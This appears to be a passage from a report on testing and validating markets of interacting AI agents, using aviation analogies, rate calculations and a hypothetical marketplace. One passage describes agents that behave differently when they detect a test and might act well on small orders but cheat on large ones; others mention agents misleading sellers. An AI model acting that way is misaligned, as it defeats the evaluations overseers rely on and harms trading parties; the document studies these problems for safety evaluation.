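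Under the Singapore Consensus's principle of *validated deployment*, deployers set release criteria suited to an agent's autonomy and the sensitivity of its work, and independent evaluators check them in realistic environments. Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that commercial secrecy can hinder testing different companies' agents together. Reid and colleagues suggest making membership conditional on joint tests, incident reports, and logs that nobody can secretly alter. These rules would cost money and reveal some business information, but aviation accepts similar burdens, and none of the rules needs a scientific breakthrough.

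### When other agents change the odds

Records are less useful when the agents themselves change how often events occur. The wind doesn't respond to a new landing system, so an old wind distribution still applies to it. In a market, the rate of a harmful event is

$$R = f \times c,$$

where $f$ is how often an opportunity for harm arises per trade and $c$ is how often the agents take it. Suppose, as an invented example, that shopping assistants get a chance to mislead a seller in one trade per 1,000 and take it 10% of the time. The rate is one misleading trade in 10,000. A new version takes the chance only 5% of the time, so a simulation with the recorded $f$ predicts that the rate will halve. But if the new assistants negotiate for longer, and chances arise in four trades per 1,000, the rate doubles instead.

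Even a comparison between two versions can therefore rank them wrongly. Aviation has milder forms of the problem, since pilots who get fewer false alerts may follow more of the real ones. In an agent market the change could be large and fast. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that is tested among a handful of rivals and faces dozens six months later. An operator can measure $f$ again after each change, but data from the old population cannot guarantee its value for the new one.

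Validating agents one at a time has a similar limit. Suppose 100 agents each make a certain mistake 1% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that 20 or more make it at the same time is practically zero. If they all run the same model and the same piece of news triggers the mistake, all 100 make it together 1% of the time. Testing any single agent would show a 1% error rate in both cases.

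Agents can also produce a bad outcome together even when none of them makes a mistake. Reid and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, where profit margins rose roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms weren't language models and had no direct way to communicate. A station that tested its own algorithm would probably have seen only that it earned more. The Singapore Consensus makes *multi-agent stability* a separate principle for this reason, and tells deployers to test for behaviour that emerges from interaction even if each agent has passed testing on its own.

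Testing single agents is still worthwhile, because an unreliable agent can pass its errors to others. But the main evidence has to come from running the agents together, as researchers did with eight self-separating aircraft.

The last condition is difficult to meet because agents may behave differently when they detect a test. Casper and Mindermann list evaluations that still work on such models among the research priorities, which suggests the problem may be partly solvable. Reid and colleagues describe one method, in which an agent is told in some runs that it is under evaluation and in others that it is in real use, with everything else the same. A difference in behaviour is a clear warning, but finding no difference is weaker evidence because the agent may not believe either statement.

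A marketplace operator can also mix small test orders into real trading, as shops do with mystery shoppers. An agent would then have few clues that an order was a test. But it might still behave well on a $20 order and cheat on one for $20,000, and the operator can't safely stage every kind of harm. If an agent's owner wants to hide something, testing is limited even in principle. Reid and colleagues point out that a single example proves an agent can do something, but proving that it can't would take an exhaustive search.

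### A marketplace with one operator

Suppose an operator admits agents from 50 companies and expects 100,000 purchases a day. It caps each purchase at $500, allows updates once a month and logs every transaction. Before opening, it decides that fewer than one purchase in 10,000 may exceed what the customer has authorised.

The marketplace operator should first use the simulation to look for ways to break that rule. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company lowers its purchasing agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The operator can easily reproduce this by lowering a customer's limit halfway through a simulated negotiation. If an agent fails, its developer can correct it before any real customer loses money.

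Testing combinations takes more work. Fifty agents form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, the operator might run each group of three 20 times, for a total of 392,000 runs. That is practical if each run simulates a short negotiation, but probably not if it simulates weeks of trading, so longer simulations would have to cover a sample of the groups.

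The operator could then open with 10,000 purchases a day. By the clean-record formula, three days without a breach, or 30,000 purchases, would show with 95% confidence that the system meets the operator's criterion. For common failures, simulation therefore only has to show that the limited opening is reasonably safe, because the live purchases can establish the final rate.

But the formula assumes that purchases are independent, and three quiet days provide little evidence of how the same agents would behave in a sudden shortage. Rare collapses are even harder to assess, because a full year without one would show with 95% confidence only that they happen less than about three times a year.

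For collapses, the operator needs protection that works even if the simulation is wrong. Automatic landing has this protection because the aircraft can safely break off its approach. Reid and colleagues suggest delays before a transaction becomes final, and automatic halts like those on stock exchanges. If purchases are evenly spread, about 700 go through in ten minutes, so a halt within that time would limit spending to about $350,000. But agents could trade much faster during a panic. The 2010 Flash Crash, which temporarily wiped about $1 trillion off American share prices, shows how quickly automated trading can move. The operator would therefore also have to cap purchases per minute.

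This marketplace could meet most of the eight conditions well enough to support useful claims about common failures. It would still need outside reviewers, because an operator that earns a commission on each sale gains when prices rise and so has little incentive to look hard for agents that keep them high.

### Agents from many developers on the open web

A developer that releases the same shopping agent on the open web can't list the agents it will meet, freeze their versions or ask to see their models. It also can't reliably tell how many people are behind them. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of about 88 each, according to Reid and colleagues. At that rate, a thousand good reviews of a seller could come from a dozen people.

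The environment that agents operate in also changes quickly. Reid and colleagues cite a UK AISI study of tools that agents can connect to, which found that the share showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. A simulation built around the earlier tools could already be out of date.

Automated cars also share open roads with drivers whom no manufacturer selected, which is a fair reason not to treat the open web as hopeless. But drivers need licences, the number of cars in a city changes slowly, and physics limits what a car can do. A driver who finds a new way to cause crashes also can't copy it to a million other cars overnight. Researchers can get the number of crashes from police records and the distance driven from mileage data, but nobody has equivalent data for agents.

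The developer can still test its own agent. Reid and colleagues advise assuming that any unknown agent may be hostile. If none of 3,000 simulated frauds drawn at random from a stated set succeeds against the shopping agent, the developer can say with 95% confidence that frauds from that set succeed less than 0.1% of the time. This result applies only to that agent and that set of attacks. It doesn't give a rate for real fraud, because real fraudsters adapt, and it doesn't show what a million copies of the agent would do to prices.

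Some of the missing conditions could improve while the web stays open. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a payment service in Australia that lets the shop and both banks see that an agent made the purchase, so at least some records are possible. Reid and colleagues also want a widely trusted body to issue identities to agents, similar to the one that issues free security certificates to websites. No such body exists for agents, and it is unclear who could legally order a halt across many platforms. Better identities would help investigators count agents and trace failures, but they wouldn't keep the population of agents or its behaviour constant.

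### Whether anyone can model a strategic population

Some researchers doubt that simulated populations can support scientific conclusions even in simpler settings. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that an agent can sound like a voter or a patient without making decisions as that person would. They also argue that the order in which agents act, the information they start with and the rules of their environment can determine the result. Researchers often present a few selected runs and seldom have a real outcome to compare them with.

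Li and Tao write about agents that stand in for people. Their first objection is weaker for an agent ecosystem because the simulation can run the same agents that will trade in the real market. It still applies to simulated customers and to any company's agent that the researchers can't obtain. Their objection about surroundings applies fully. In Microsoft's artificial market, assistants overwhelmingly took the first offer, so if a simulator always lets one seller answer first, it could make that seller look unbeatable.

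Others share at least part of this doubt. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for such audits in its title. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls validating emergent behaviour a challenge, although it notes that some studies report impressive results.

Supporters of ecosystem testing don't claim to have solved the problem either. The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research on how AI systems interact, and its *Sandboxes and Testbeds* invites proposals for test environments in which realistic numbers of advanced agents interact over long periods, use real tools and face economic constraints. The foundation also wants researchers to establish when people should and shouldn't trust the conclusions, which is close to what helicopter engineers call a domain of validation. It suggests that smaller models could imitate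 the advanced ones to save money, but researchers would then have to validate the imitation too.

Reid and colleagues likewise see a "wide validity gap" between today's simplified simulations and real deployments. In an earlier report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), the group asks whether a simulation brings out every way the system could fail. For coordination failures, testing this would mean varying what each agent knows, how much time it has and how freely it can communicate.

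The sceptics have the better case on accident rates, because nobody has shown that a simulated population can predict how often a real one will suffer a rare collective failure, and adaptive agents make every part of that calculation less stable. Their objections matter much less when the aim is to find faults. Tuan and Sanyal describe an agent that screened new customers at a Vietnamese bank. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. A simulation check then flagged the cause, a rule that dropped the accent marks from Vietnamese names, which the bank could recognise as wrong without an accurate failure rate.

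The same approach works for groups of agents. Reid and colleagues recommend feeding a system delayed replies, corrupted messages and contradictory results to see whether the fault stays contained or spreads. A cascade in such a test is worth investigating even if nobody knows how often the trigger will occur.

Ranking designs is harder, because the simulation's errors may not affect them equally. A partial remedy, used in aviation, is to compare the designs in several models. In three encounter models, TCAS 7.1 reduced risk when one pilot ignored the advisory, though by different amounts. A marketplace operator could likewise compare immediate sales with a one-hour delay while varying the order in which agents act, the models behind them and the simulated customers. If the delay reduces losses in every version, the operator has a reasonable case for trying it with a limited number of real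 purchases. If the ranking changes when the simulated customers change, the operator needs to study real customers before choosing.
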